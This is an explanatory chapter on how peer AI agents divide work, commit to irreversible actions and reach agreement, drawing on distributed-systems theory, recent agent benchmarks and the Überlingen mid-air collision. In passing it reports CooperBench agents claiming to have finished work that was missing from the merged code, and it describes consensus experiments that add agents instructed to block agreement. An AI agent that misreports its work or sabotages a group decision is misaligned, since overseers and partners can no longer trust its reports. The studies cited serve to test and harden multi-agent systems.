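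Relic enforces rules in software. One rule blocks a change to an interface until the author and a reviewer have compared it with the written definition and produced current test results. In a controlled comparison with GPT-5.6 Terra, new agents passed 25.4% of the test cases without inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules and 41.2% when software also enforced them. Enforcement added 6.5 percentage points over reading alone (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 15.6), so it probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The rules covered many parts of the work, not only the exchange of evidence.

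Agents can check whether their beliefs match by stopping before an important step, answering the same few questions independently and comparing their answers. Independence matters because an agent that sees its partner's answer first may adopt it. In the payment incident, each agent could state before a restart whether the backup is complete, who confirmed that and what the customers have been told.

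Suppose two agents are each wrong about a yes-or-no question 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will disagree 18% of the time and share a mistake 1% of the time. If they usually make the same errors, they might disagree only 4% of the time and share a mistake 8% of the time. The second pair looks better aligned, but comparing their answers would miss far more errors. The agents should therefore check the answers against a source outside the conversation, such as the backup log, even when they agree.

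Controlled tests of agents comparing their beliefs are hard to find. Some evidence suggests that constant updates are unhelpful. One CooperBench program inserted the full task list before every step, about 17 times per agent. When the developers inserted it only after a change, the success rate rose from 50% in one run to an average of 58% in two. That difference is barely larger than the noise, but it gives no reason to repeat unchanged information. It makes more sense for agents to compare beliefs when something changes, or before an action that is hard to undo.

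Small gains from any of these methods need to be confirmed by repeated tests. Giving a task list to pairs of agents with shared code raised success from 42% to 50% in one CooperBench program and lowered it from 56% to 48% in the other. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two coordination designs on 29 tasks that both had failed on the first attempt. On the second attempt, each design beat the other on five tasks, and they tied on the other 19.

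Developers could reward models for the result of joint work, so that they learn to take a partner's plans into account. The CooperBench team told Stanford HAI that it expects training to achieve more than better prompts. The benchmark's successful runs give this view some support. In them, a few agents divided roles, negotiated and confirmed boundaries without specific instructions, which suggests that the ability exists but is unreliable. Work on such training has begun, as the project has released a fine-tuned model named "cooperator" in its CooperBench collection. A convincing test would train a model with one set of partners and then measure it with unfamiliar ones, since two copies trained together could learn habits that no other agent shares.

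## Dividing work and committing to joint actions

Agents with compatible beliefs still have to settle who does what. In the payment incident, all three agents may know that somebody must find the customers the shop charged twice, but each may leave it to the others, or all three may start at once. Peers can avoid both outcomes by bidding for tasks or by claiming them from a shared list. The agents have to agree on an irreversible action before any of them takes it.

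### Bidding for a task

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, treated the division of work as a discussion between agents that have tasks and agents that may be able to do them. He demonstrated the protocol on a network of sensors. An agent with a task to give away is that task's manager, and the agent that wins it is the contractor. These roles last only as long as the task, and an agent can manage one task while working as a contractor on another. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts.

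The exchange starts with an announcement that contains a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must include and a deadline. Suppose the diagnosis agent announces the search for double charges. Any agent that can read the payment records may bid by 14:20, and each bid must give a finishing time. The repair agent bids 15:10 and the customer agent bids 14:50. At 14:20 the diagnosis agent awards the task to the customer agent, which is now committed to returning the result.

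In this arrangement, the manager chooses among bids, and each potential contractor compares the announcements it has received and bids on those that suit it. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) proposed this approach for loosely coupled machines, which spend far more time working than communicating.

Bidding is harder when several managers announce tasks at about the same time. If the customer agent bids on two tasks as though it were free for both, it may win both and finish one late. If it bids on only one, it may win nothing and sit idle. Some later versions of the protocol let a contractor back out of a task by accepting a penalty fixed in advance. With language models, the manager also has to judge whether a promised finishing time is realistic, since an agent that underestimates how long its work will take can win every task it bids for.

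### Bidding without a manager

Choi, Brunet and How (2009) removed the manager in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. In their consensus-based bundle algorithm, each agent keeps a list of the highest bid it knows for each task and who made it. The agents alternate between two steps. First, each agent builds a bundle, an ordered list of tasks it is bidding on, by repeatedly adding the task that gains it the most among those where its bid beats the highest it knows. The agents then exchange bid lists with their neighbours and keep the higher bid for each task.

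An agent that finds a higher bid for one of its tasks drops that task and every task it added afterwards. It calculated its bids for the later tasks assuming it would do the lost task first, so those bids are out of date.

Suppose three jobs remain once payments resume. The table shows how well each agent would do each job, on a scale from 0 to 10, if it did that job first. Each agent can take two jobs, and it bids two points less for its second because it would finish that one later.

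| Agent | Find double charges | Write incident report | Test new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Repair | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Customer | 9 | 6 | 1 |

The bidding then goes as follows:

| Round | Diagnosis | Repair | Customer | Highest bids after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charges 8, report 5 | Test 9, report 6 | Charges 9, report 4 | Charges: customer 9. Report: repair 6. Test: repair 9 |
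| 2 | Report 7 | Test 9, report 6 | Charges 9 | Charges: customer 9. Report: diagnosis 7. Test: repair 9 |
| 3 | Report 7 | Test 9 | Charges 9 | No change |

In the first round, the diagnosis agent bids only 5 for the report because it expects to search for double charges first. When it learns that the customer agent has bid 9 for the search, it drops both jobs. The report would now be its first job, so it bids 7. This beats the repair agent's bid of 6, and the repair agent drops the report. In the third round, no agent has a better bid and all three lists match, so the agents can start work.

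The result scores 25 points, the most possible in this example. Choi, Brunet and How proved that, in general, the agents divide the work without conflicts, and that the total score is at least half the best possible if the agents' information is accurate. The agents need to agree only on the bids, so they can avoid conflicts even when their information about the situation differs.

The proof assumes that a job never becomes more valuable to an agent because the agent has already taken another. That assumption can fail in ordinary office work. An agent that has just searched the payment records for double charges may write a better incident report, so winning the search should raise its bid for the report. The algorithm also needs agents to score jobs on a common scale. Language models can produce such scores easily, but a team would have to check them against past results before relying on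 them.

### Claiming tasks from a queue

Bidding is most useful when agents differ in ability. Copies of one model with the same tools differ little, so they can claim tasks from a shared queue. The queue has to check that a task is free and record the claim in a single step. Otherwise, two agents could both see that the task is free and start it.

If the agent holding a task fails, a permanent claim would block that task forever. A lease avoids this by lapsing at a set time unless the holder renews it. The difficulty is that a lapsed lease doesn't prove that the holder has failed. It may only be slow, and it may come back:

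| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The repair agent claims the test of the new limit and gets a ten-minute lease with claim number 7 |
| 14:05 | It renews the lease until 14:15, then loses its connection |
| 14:15 | The lease lapses and the task is free again |
| 14:16 | The diagnosis agent claims the task and gets number 8 |
| 14:20 | The repair agent reconnects and tries to save its result under number 7 |

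The store rejects anything submitted under claim number 7 because it has already issued number 8. Without this check, the late result could overwrite the new holder's work. Claim numbers protect only systems that check them. If the task had been to email customers, the mail service would have sent both agents' messages because it doesn't check claim numbers.

A short lease can expire while a healthy agent waits for a long response from its model, but a long lease makes the team wait for an agent that has stopped. If ordinary software renews the lease automatically, the renewals show only that a program is running, and an agent stuck in a loop could hold its task indefinitely. The store should therefore also limit the number of renewals or require evidence of progress.

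### DeLM

DeLM, Mao and colleagues' system with a shared log and queue, does not use leases to recover from the failure of an agent holding a task. The software tracks whether each agent is starting, running or finished, and shows this to the others. If an agent stops before completing its task, any agent that needs the result produces it in its own workspace, reusing whatever the first agent had shared. An agent waits for a running holder only when it has nothing else to do, and then only for a limited time. Duplicate work is wasteful but harmless, because every agent assembles and submits its own complete solution.

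The shared log, which Mao and colleagues call the shared context, takes over the main agent's job of passing on results. It has three kinds of entry: a fact supported by observations, a failed approach, and a summary of a completed task. Entries for facts and failed approaches include their evidence and scope. Agents can attach files, which other agents can compare with the originals or copy into their own workspaces. The software blocks any copy that would overwrite local changes it cannot account for.

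Nobody can edit an entry. An agent that finds a mistake adds a failure entry, and the correction follows as another entry. Adding entries instead of editing them lets agents write at the same time without asking permission. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) discusses the theory behind this, the CALM theorem, which says that programs can stay consistent without coordination if they only add information, but not if they withdraw it.

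The original June 2026 abstract describes the log as a "shared verified context". In the revised paper, no central checker verifies the entries, and agents may publish a useful result before running new tests, so a false entry can spread until an agent tests it. Each agent must derive its own checks from the original task and resolve any recorded failure that affects its solution before submitting.

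In one task, four agents were designing an optical device when two began adjusting the same five measurements. One noticed the other's claim in the shared log, stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design. An orchestrator might have discovered the overlap only when both agents reported back.

Mao and colleagues compared DeLM with single agents and with teams under a main agent. They used ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a live command line), ten from DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming jobs), and SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the average accuracy, time and total cost per task. The single agents are Codex with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, and mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Flash. For teams under a main agent, the table gives results for the more accurate of the arrangements tested.

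| Benchmark and model | One agent | Team with a main agent | DeLM, two agents | DeLM, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | 71.7%, 27 min, $9.01 | 71.7%, 20 min, $25.80 | 85.0%, 17 min, $13.65 | 81.7%, 13 min, $23.90 |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7%, 131 min, $20.31 | 80.0%, 139 min, $30.88 | 93.3%, 65 min, $17.91 | 89.2%, 53 min, $29.98 |
| DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra | 88.3%, 17 min, $9.40 | 90.0%, 16 min, $24.97 | 98.3%, 13 min, $16.83 | 90.0%, 12 min, $30.87 |
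| DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7%, 50 min, $12.01 | 73.3%, 47 min, $12.11 | 88.3%, 33 min, $12.15 | 90.8%, 32 min, $24.49 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | 54.7%, 92 s, $0.26 | 55.3%, 90 s, $0.24 | 63.7%, 72 s, $0.24 | 66.1%, 61 s, $0.47 |

Two agents in DeLM were faster and more accurate than one in every comparison. Four agents were even faster, but they were less accurate than two agents on three of the four sets of long tasks. Mao and colleagues explain that with four agents, each one builds less of its own solution, so a defect in one shared part can spoil several submissions.

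The accuracy figures for the long tasks are uncertain. Each comes from only ten tasks run three times, and the tasks were chosen because they took a single agent a long time, which is where sharing work should help most. With GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation across runs was 13 percentage points for two DeLM agents and 12 for one agent, about as large as the difference in accuracy between the two setups.

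Whether DeLM saves money depends on how many solutions the user needs. The project page of Mao and colleagues gives the June abstract's claim that DeLM cut the cost per task on SWE-bench Verified by about half. In the revised paper, two DeLM agents cost the same per task as the best team with a main agent, and four cost about twice as much. DeLM's cost per submission is half that team's because every DeLM agent submits a solution, but a user who needs only one working program still pays for all the agents.

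The researchers tested what made DeLM fast by removing one feature at a time from the two-agent version on Terminal-Bench. With any one feature removed, two agents worked at 0.82 to 1.09 times the speed of one, compared with 1.54 or 2.02 times for the full system. Hiding who was working on what caused the largest slowdown, because agents then claimed overlapping work. Accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points, so no single feature explains most of the gain in accuracy.

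DeLM is less suited to counting and sorting large sets of records. On OOLONG, a benchmark of such tasks, it scored 53.3%, while a single system that processed the records with code scored 56.0%. Combining the two raised the score to 64.0%.

### Actions that nobody can take back

A DeLM agent that makes a mistake can discard its changes and try again. An agent that refunds a customer or restarts a live database has changed something outside its workspace. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort the effects of tool calls by what software can do about them:

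| Effect | In the payment incident | What the software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | A notice waiting in the outbox | Hold it back, and delete it if the plan changes |
| Reversible | A higher connection limit | Set the old value again |
| Irreversible | An email that has reached a customer | Delay it until the decision is final |

A restart belongs in the last row because it interrupts every payment in progress. Agents may search logs and draft messages freely, but they should agree before a restart.

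*Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole stretch of an agent's work as a database transaction. The software commits the work only if it meets the task's conditions, and otherwise reverses or compensates for its effects. *Cordon* (2026) adds that the software should hold back effects outside the system until it has checked them against the user's current intention, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. Once an effect has left the system, the software can only record it and try to compensate.

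Compensation is a new action that makes up for an earlier one, such as a refund for a wrong charge. It may need permissions the agent lacks, it can fail, and it may not reverse every consequence, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. If the wrong charge caused a customer's rent payment to fail, for example, a refund does not reverse that. Only 27 of the 435 works reviewed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) had any mechanism for reversing an agent's actions.

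An error message, like a timeout, does not prove that an action failed. If a repair agent gets an error after ordering a database restart, it should check the database's last start time before ordering another restart.

### Proposals that both agents can execute

In *CoAct*, each agent uses read-only tools on its own and writes its findings to a shared memory, but the agents jointly choose any action that would change a shared or outside system. In the payment incident, all three agents could read logs at the same time, but the repair agent could not restart the database until the group selected the restart from the proposed actions.

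The design did better than a single agent, parallel agents that did not communicate, and agents that talked without a fixed structure. It also used fewer tokens than unstructured discussion. The tests covered mathematics, web research, financial analysis and helping users with tasks that change stored data. Larger teams and stronger models did not always do better, so adding members may not make a group's joint decisions safer.

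In *GenCoord*, an agent's proposal lists the steps it will take and the steps it wants its partner to take afterwards. The partner can accept the proposal, reject it or make a counteroffer. Once the agents agree, ordinary software checks that the two lists fit together before it records a commitment, so an unanswered proposal commits neither agent.

The commitment also specifies when each duty begins. *C*(*d*, *c*, *p*, *q*) means that agent *d* owes agent *c* the result *q* once condition *p* is true. Suppose the diagnosis agent promises a list of double-charged customers, and the customer agent promises to write to them. Let *H* be verified receipt of the list and *T* the sending of the messages. There are then two commitments:

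- *C*(diagnosis, customer, true, *H*): the diagnosis agent owes the list from the start.
- *C*(customer, diagnosis, *H*, *T*): the customer agent owes the messages only after the list has arrived.

Software checks what was delivered instead of relying on the sender's report. In CooperBench, by contrast, agents sometimes reported finishing work that was missing from the merged code.

*GenCoord* tested two agents in the game Minecraft, where they had to make and deliver objects. Each agent had information the other lacked, such as which of them was supposed to do the crafting. Small models with 0.8 billion parameters completed all 128 tasks whether they used free conversation, a standard structured format or *GenCoord*'s compact notation. The median time to a commitment was 7.13 seconds with conversation, 7.07 with the standard format and 2.27 with the compact notation. The two structured formats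 contained the same fields, so the compact notation was faster because the agents had less to write.

With a larger DeepSeek model, the compact notation succeeded in all 768 trials and conversation in 766, but conversation produced 2.8 times as much output. Committing to several steps at once also helped the small models, which succeeded in 98.1% of trials on unfamiliar kinds of task, compared with 91.3% when they decided again at an intermediate step. These worlds did not change during a task and no messages got lost, so the tests do not show how much harm a long commitment does when circumstances change.

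### Two-phase commit and the database restart

More than two parties may have to prepare for one action. Databases use two-phase commit for this, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that it also works across queues and other services. One participant, the coordinator, asks the others to vote on a proposed action, which goes ahead only if everyone votes yes. The coordinator does not have to be a leader, because it applies this fixed rule without judging the proposal.

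Suppose the repair agent coordinates the restart. The payment processor's agent has to hold new payments while the database is down, the customer agent has to publish a notice, and the engineer has to confirm the backup.

1. The repair agent records a proposal to restart the database and asks the other three for their votes by 14:40.
2. The processor's agent checks that it can hold payments for ten minutes, reserves the space and votes yes. The customer agent prepares its notice and votes yes. The engineer checks the backup and votes yes.
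3. The repair agent records the decision to go ahead, which is now final, and sends it to the others.
4. The processor's agent stops sending payments, the customer agent publishes the notice, and both report that they have done so.
5. The repair agent restarts the database, checks that it is running and tells the processor's agent to resume.

If the engineer finds that the backup is incomplete, she votes no. The repair agent then records that the restart is cancelled, the processor's agent releases its reserved space, and the customer agent discards its notice. The same happens if a vote does not arrive by 14:40, and in either case nobody has yet done anything that needs undoing.

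The procedure can block after a participant votes yes. Suppose the repair agent crashes just after collecting the votes. The processor's agent can't withdraw, because the repair agent may have recorded a decision to go ahead and told the customer agent. It can't go ahead either, because the repair agent may have missed a vote and called off the restart. It can ask the customer agent and follow the decision if the customer agent knows it. If the customer agent has not voted, it can still refuse, and both can withdraw. But if both have voted yes and neither knows the decision, they have to keep their promises and wait until someone can read the repair agent's record.

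Participants cannot safely end this wait with a timeout, because each would have to guess the decision and may guess differently from the others. Lost messages can also prolong the wait. As with the two generals, no number of acknowledgements can guarantee that everyone acts by a deadline, so two-phase commit delays the action rather than letting some participants commit while others abort. The usual remedy is to keep copies of the coordinator's record on several machines, so that another agent can read the decision or finish making it. Those machines must then agree on what the record contains.

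Two-phase commit also doesn't check whether votes are correct. If software let the customer agent vote in the engineer's place, a mistaken yes would restart an unprotected database even if every agent followed the protocol. The restart tool should therefore also check for the engineer's confirmation.

### What agreement costs when members fail

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that if even one member may crash, no deterministic procedure for reaching agreement can guarantee both that the members never disagree and that they always reach a decision. The proof assumes that every message eventually arrives, but that there is no upper limit on how long it takes or on how slowly a member works.

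This is because the other members cannot tell a crashed member from a slow one. They cannot wait forever, but if they decide without the missing member, its late message may still matter. The proof shows that some starting position leaves both outcomes open, and that an unlucky series of delays can keep them open indefinitely. Practical systems work within this limit by never allowing two different decisions and guaranteeing a decision only while messages arrive reasonably fast. Others use random choices, which make an endless delay vanishingly unlikely.

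The number of members a group needs depends on how its members can fail. If up to *f* of a group's *n* members may be faulty, the group must be able to decide after *n* − *f* replies, because the other *f* members may never answer. Any two sets of *n* − *f* members have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common.

If faulty members only crash, one common member is enough to prevent two conflicting decisions, because it will not support both. The group therefore needs *n* − 2*f* ≥ 1, or

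*n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

Any majority of such a group can then decide. Three copies of a coordinator's record survive one crash, and five survive two.

A member that misleads the others can support one decision in one set and a different decision in the other. All *f* faulty members could be among those the sets have in common, so at least one more is needed. This gives *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

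A group needs at least four members to tolerate one that tells different partners different things, and at least seven to tolerate two. Computer scientists call such arbitrary faults Byzantine. The faulty member need not be malicious, since an agent that has misread its instructions can behave the same way.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states that the classical theorem assumes members work in synchronised rounds, every member can reach every other, messages arrive reliably, and each receiver knows who sent them. Under these assumptions, exact agreement takes at least *f* + 1 rounds. A synchronised group can reach agreement with fewer members if they can sign messages with unforgeable signatures and forward the signed copies, because a member that contradicts itself then leaves proof.

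For language models, the most doubtful assumption is that at most *f* members are faulty. Copies of one model can all misread something in the same way, which makes them all faulty at once, and adding another copy will not help.

### Do language models reach agreement?

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether agents could agree on a number when none had anything to gain from a particular answer. Each agent started with a number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sent all the others a proposed number and a reason, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if they all held the same number and one of them had started with it.

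Only 41.6% of 600 games succeeded, even with no faulty agents. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its games, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Mentioning that some agents might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were malicious. Most failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on a wrong number.

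The researchers then took a group of eight honest agents and added one to four agents instructed to prevent agreement. Even one made success fall sharply, again mostly because the group never finished.

A simple program could solve the version without faulty agents in a single exchange by having every agent take the lowest number it had seen. The result therefore means that these models did not reliably settle on a common rule in conversation, not that the task is hard.

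Anand and Pappas tried having software apply part of a rule for choosing each agent's next number. Their groups had fifteen honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and a varying number of malicious agents. With *f* malicious agents in a group, the software removed the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals before an honest agent saw them. The agent then chose its next number from the rest.

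With this filter, nearly all groups agreed. At one setting, groups with two malicious agents agreed in 10% of trials without the filter and in 100% with it. The filter also worked when it removed the six highest and six lowest proposals but the group had fewer than six malicious agents. With no malicious agents, it raised agreement from 60% to 100%, probably because the remaining numbers were closer together.

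These results rest on 10 to 30 trials per setting, and the malicious agents always pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter would remove their proposals. An agent that proposed plausible numbers in the middle could get past the filter. Both studies also used small open models, so their failure rates probably don't apply to the strongest current systems. The results are still a good reason to have ordinary software apply the rule for agreement, because that removes a source of failure with little extra work.

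### Why agreement does not make a decision correct

An agreement protocol ensures that the members reach the same decision, and it may also ensure that one of them proposed it, but it does not check whether the decision is correct. Suppose five agents estimate when a backup will finish. Four rely on an outdated note and answer between 14:30 and 14:40. The fifth has read the backup log and answers 16:00. A filter that removes the highest and lowest answers discards the only correct one, and the agents quickly agree on a time that is too early.

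Shared mistakes also make voting less useful. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time when they always make the same mistakes.

The same problem appears when agents keep their commitments. One *GenCoord* test deliberately gave agents the wrong feedback about who should do the crafting. The agents fulfilled all 403 commitments they made but completed none of the 480 tasks as specified. In other runs, where agents chose the assignment from written descriptions, 2,181 of the 2,198 failures after a commitment occurred because the agents correctly carried out the wrong assignment. Checking only whether the agents did what they agreed to do would have missed nearly all of these failures.

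Agents should not settle some questions by vote. For example, even if three agents all agree that a restart is safe, only the engineer can lift the blocker.

### Sharing how a decision would change

A bid or vote shows an agent's choice but not what would change it. In Chopra and colleagues' Ripple Effect Protocol, each agent sends its decision along with a sensitivity, a short statement of how the decision would change under other conditions. A company in a supply chain might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%.

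Each agent combines its neighbours' sensitivities into a few settings that guide its next decision, such as a target stock level. For numerical signals, the update is

*θ*(*t* + 1) = *θ*(*t*) − *η* × *g*(*t*),

where *θ* is the agent's current settings, *g* the combined signal from its neighbours and *η* the size of the adjustment. If the sensitivities are in words, a language model reads them and proposes the adjustment. Over several rounds, information about one agent's constraints can reach agents it never contacts directly.

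Chopra and colleagues compared this with agents that shared their decisions and reasons but no sensitivities. They used three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Decisions and reasons only | With sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer Game | Companies in a supply chain order stock, and demand suddenly doubles | Total cost $7,300, more than 10 rounds to stabilise | Total cost $4,251, 3 to 4 rounds to stabilise |
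| Fishbanks | Fishing companies decide where to send their boats | Fish stocks fall quickly, companies lose money | Fish population 28.9% healthier, sustainability score 25.2% higher, no losses |
| Movie Scheduling | Twenty agents look for a time and price that suit them | At most 35% agree | 70% to 75% agree |

In the Beer Game, a large order can mean a lasting rise in demand or a brief one. Suppliers who don't know which it is overreact to the orders they receive, and the swings grow along the chain. The total cost was $4,251 when agents expressed sensitivities in words and $4,680 when they used numbers, perhaps because words let an agent add that a spike seemed temporary. In Fishbanks, the protocol kept the fish population above the critical level for two more seasons, but the agents still overfished and the population declined.

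The evidence is preliminary. Each result comes from three to five trials with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024. The headline claim of a 41% to 100% improvement does not hold for Fishbanks, where the reported gains range from 16% to 29%. The agents with sensitivities also had both extra information and a way to turn messages into common settings, while the other agents had neither, so either difference could explain the gain.

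The protocol also assumes that agents are honest and work in synchronised rounds. A fishing company could break the honesty assumption by promising to hold back if the others did, then sending out its whole fleet. A team should not treat every condition as a sensitivity. The repair agent might usefully report, as a sensitivity, that it would restart the database half an hour earlier if the processor could hold payments. But "no restart before the engineer confirms the backup" must stay out of the calculation, because an agent that combines it with its neighbours' preferences could turn a prohibition into a later starting time.

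## Coordinating when time is short

The vote on the database restart stayed open until 14:40, and a late answer only cancelled the plan. Some decisions cannot wait that long, and the agents may have time for only a few messages or none.

### The time budget

Let *n* be the number of messages that have to follow one another, *t* the time each takes, *a* the time the action takes and *D* the time until the deadline. The agents can finish in time only if

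*n* × *t* + *a* ≤ *D*.

Suppose the shop's payment processor announces that in ten seconds it will reject every payment still waiting. The repair agent can save those payments by redirecting them to a second processor. Each message between agents takes three seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for a model to read and write. The diagnosis agent's instruction arrives after three seconds, the read-back after six and the confirmation after nine. If redirecting takes two seconds, the one second left is too short. The team had time for only two messages.

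The loop could still prevent a wrong action, because the diagnosis agent can object by the ninth second if the read-back contains a mistake. But a corrected instruction needs its own read-back and confirmation, and the confirmation would arrive after fifteen seconds.

Designers should plan for slow replies rather than average ones. If each message has a 10% chance of taking six seconds instead of three, 27% of three-message loops will miss the deadline even if the action takes no time. Groups are delayed more often because each round waits for the slowest agent. With ten agents and the same 10% chance, 65% of rounds will take six seconds. Faster models help a great deal, since a loop takes three seconds at one second per message, but designers still need to count rounds.

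### Stale messages and late warnings

A message describes the situation as it was when the sender last checked. If the diagnosis agent checks the payment queue and takes three seconds to write a message, and the message waits another three seconds before the repair agent reads it, the repair agent acts on information that is at least six seconds old.

A message that arrives after the decision can do more harm than one that never arrives, even when each agent acts sensibly on the information it has. Suppose the diagnosis agent sees the first processor recover briefly and writes "stay with the first processor". Before the message arrives, the processor fails again and the repair agent redirects the payments. The repair agent then reads the message as a new instruction and sends the payments back to the failed processor.

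To prevent this, each message can include the time of the observation, an expiry time and the number of the decision it concerns. Ordinary software then discards expired messages, much as a store rejects a result under an old claim number after a lease has lapsed. The agents need clocks that roughly agree, and they may lose a late message that was still true. Prohibitions should not expire this way. If a message forbids restarting the database before the engineer confirms the backup, that rule stays in force until she lifts it, however old the message is.

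Cooking games are convenient for testing how agents cope with delay. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) describes a version of the video game Overcooked in which a person and an agent share a kitchen, beef can overcook and orders expire. The game advances every quarter of a second, so an agent that takes three seconds to reply misses twelve steps, and its human partner may have done the job by then.

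*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) measured how much such delays hurt performance. In two simulated worlds, one of them a kitchen, an assistant advised a simulated user. Every response took two steps of the simulated clock in one set of runs, and as long as the model really needed in the other. Five frontier models accessed over the internet all did worse with their real delays, in both worlds. In the kitchen, Gemini 4 Argon's success rate fell from 60.9% to 33.1%, dropping below that of Meta's Muse Glimmer, which changed little.

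Part of the loss came from late warnings, because an assistant could recognise that the user was about to make a mistake but warn them only after they had made it. A designer who relied on the untimed results would have chosen the wrong model for this kitchen. The figures do not measure a leaderless team, since the assistants were helping a user rather than sharing a task with peers, but a peer's warning also takes time to write.

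### How two aircraft avoid each other

Airliners carry automated equipment that coordinates with its counterpart on another aircraft within seconds, with neither in charge. The standard system is TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). The International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) introduced a successor, ACAS X, into the international standards in its Xa and Xo versions.

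The guide to TCAS II from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that each unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, tracks their distance and altitude, and divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left. Two aircraft ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds. The first alert, a traffic advisory, only prepares the pilots. The second, a resolution advisory, gives them a vertical manoeuvre such as "climb". According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the second alert typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and the pilots should begin to respond within five seconds.

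When both aircraft have the equipment, each unit chooses its advisory as follows:

1. It checks whether the other aircraft has already sent it a restriction, such as "do not pass above".
2. If so, it chooses the direction that the restriction leaves open.
3. If not, it projects its own path upwards and downwards and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.
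4. It sends the other aircraft the matching restriction. A unit that has chosen to climb restricts the other to descending or staying below.
5. It chooses how strong a manoeuvre to advise, usually the one that disturbs the flight least while giving enough separation.

In most encounters where both units issue an advisory, one detects the threat slightly earlier. That unit chooses a direction based on the geometry of the encounter, and the other takes the opposite direction. Each unit repeats its restriction at least once a second while the threat lasts, and the receiving unit records it without replying. EUROCONTROL calls "coordination" a misleading word for this, because the units only transmit their intended directions and never negotiate.

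The exchange is fast because neither aircraft waits for an acknowledgement. Acknowledgements could not produce certainty over an unreliable channel anyway, as the two generals problem shows. If no restriction arrives, a unit treats the other aircraft as unequipped and chooses a direction from the geometry of the encounter. Both aircraft could then choose the same direction, but neither would lose the remaining seconds waiting for an answer.

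The same clash can occur when both units detect the threat at the same moment. Every aircraft has a unique 24-bit address, and in this case the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice. The aircraft with the lower address may not reverse to resolve the clash, since otherwise both might reverse and clash again. The reversal can come on the next processing cycle, and a cycle lasts one second, according to a 2024 FAA presentation.

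The exchange is more complicated with three or more aircraft because each pair coordinates separately. A unit then tries to select a single advisory that suits every threat, but the FAA notes that this advisory may not provide the intended separation from all of them.

ACAS Xa coordinates with other aircraft by the same rules. It can also broadcast its intention in a form that future systems with simpler radio equipment could receive. Another version, ACAS Xu, adds horizontal manoeuvres, but it coordinates only vertically with aircraft that can only climb or descend. Operators can therefore introduce a new system without replacing every older one, but a new system and an older one can coordinate using only the options both have.

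The FAA cites safety studies in which TCAS II reduced near collisions by more than 90 percent, although it also caused a few. That result depends on accurate altitude reports and on pilots responding as the system's designers expected.

### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet under the control of the centre in Zurich, and both carried working TCAS units. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders:

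| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew begins to descend, and at the same moment TCAS issues "climb, climb" | TCAS issues "descend, descend", and the crew complies about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | The descent continues |
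| 21:35:10 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb", but the descent continues | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The two TCAS units produced compatible advisories 36 seconds before the collision, but the Tupolev's advisory conflicted with the controller's instruction. TCAS is independent by design and takes no account of what a controller has told the pilots. The controller gave his first instruction before either advisory existed and repeated it before either crew had reported one.

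The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the advisory, the copilot pointed out that it called for a climb, and the captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. They then had a few seconds to choose between the advisory and the controller. The controller also told them the other aircraft was to their right, although their display showed it to their left.

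According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew followed his instruction instead of the TCAS advisory. Two wider failures contributed to these. For years, the Zurich centre had tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested, and the international and national rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

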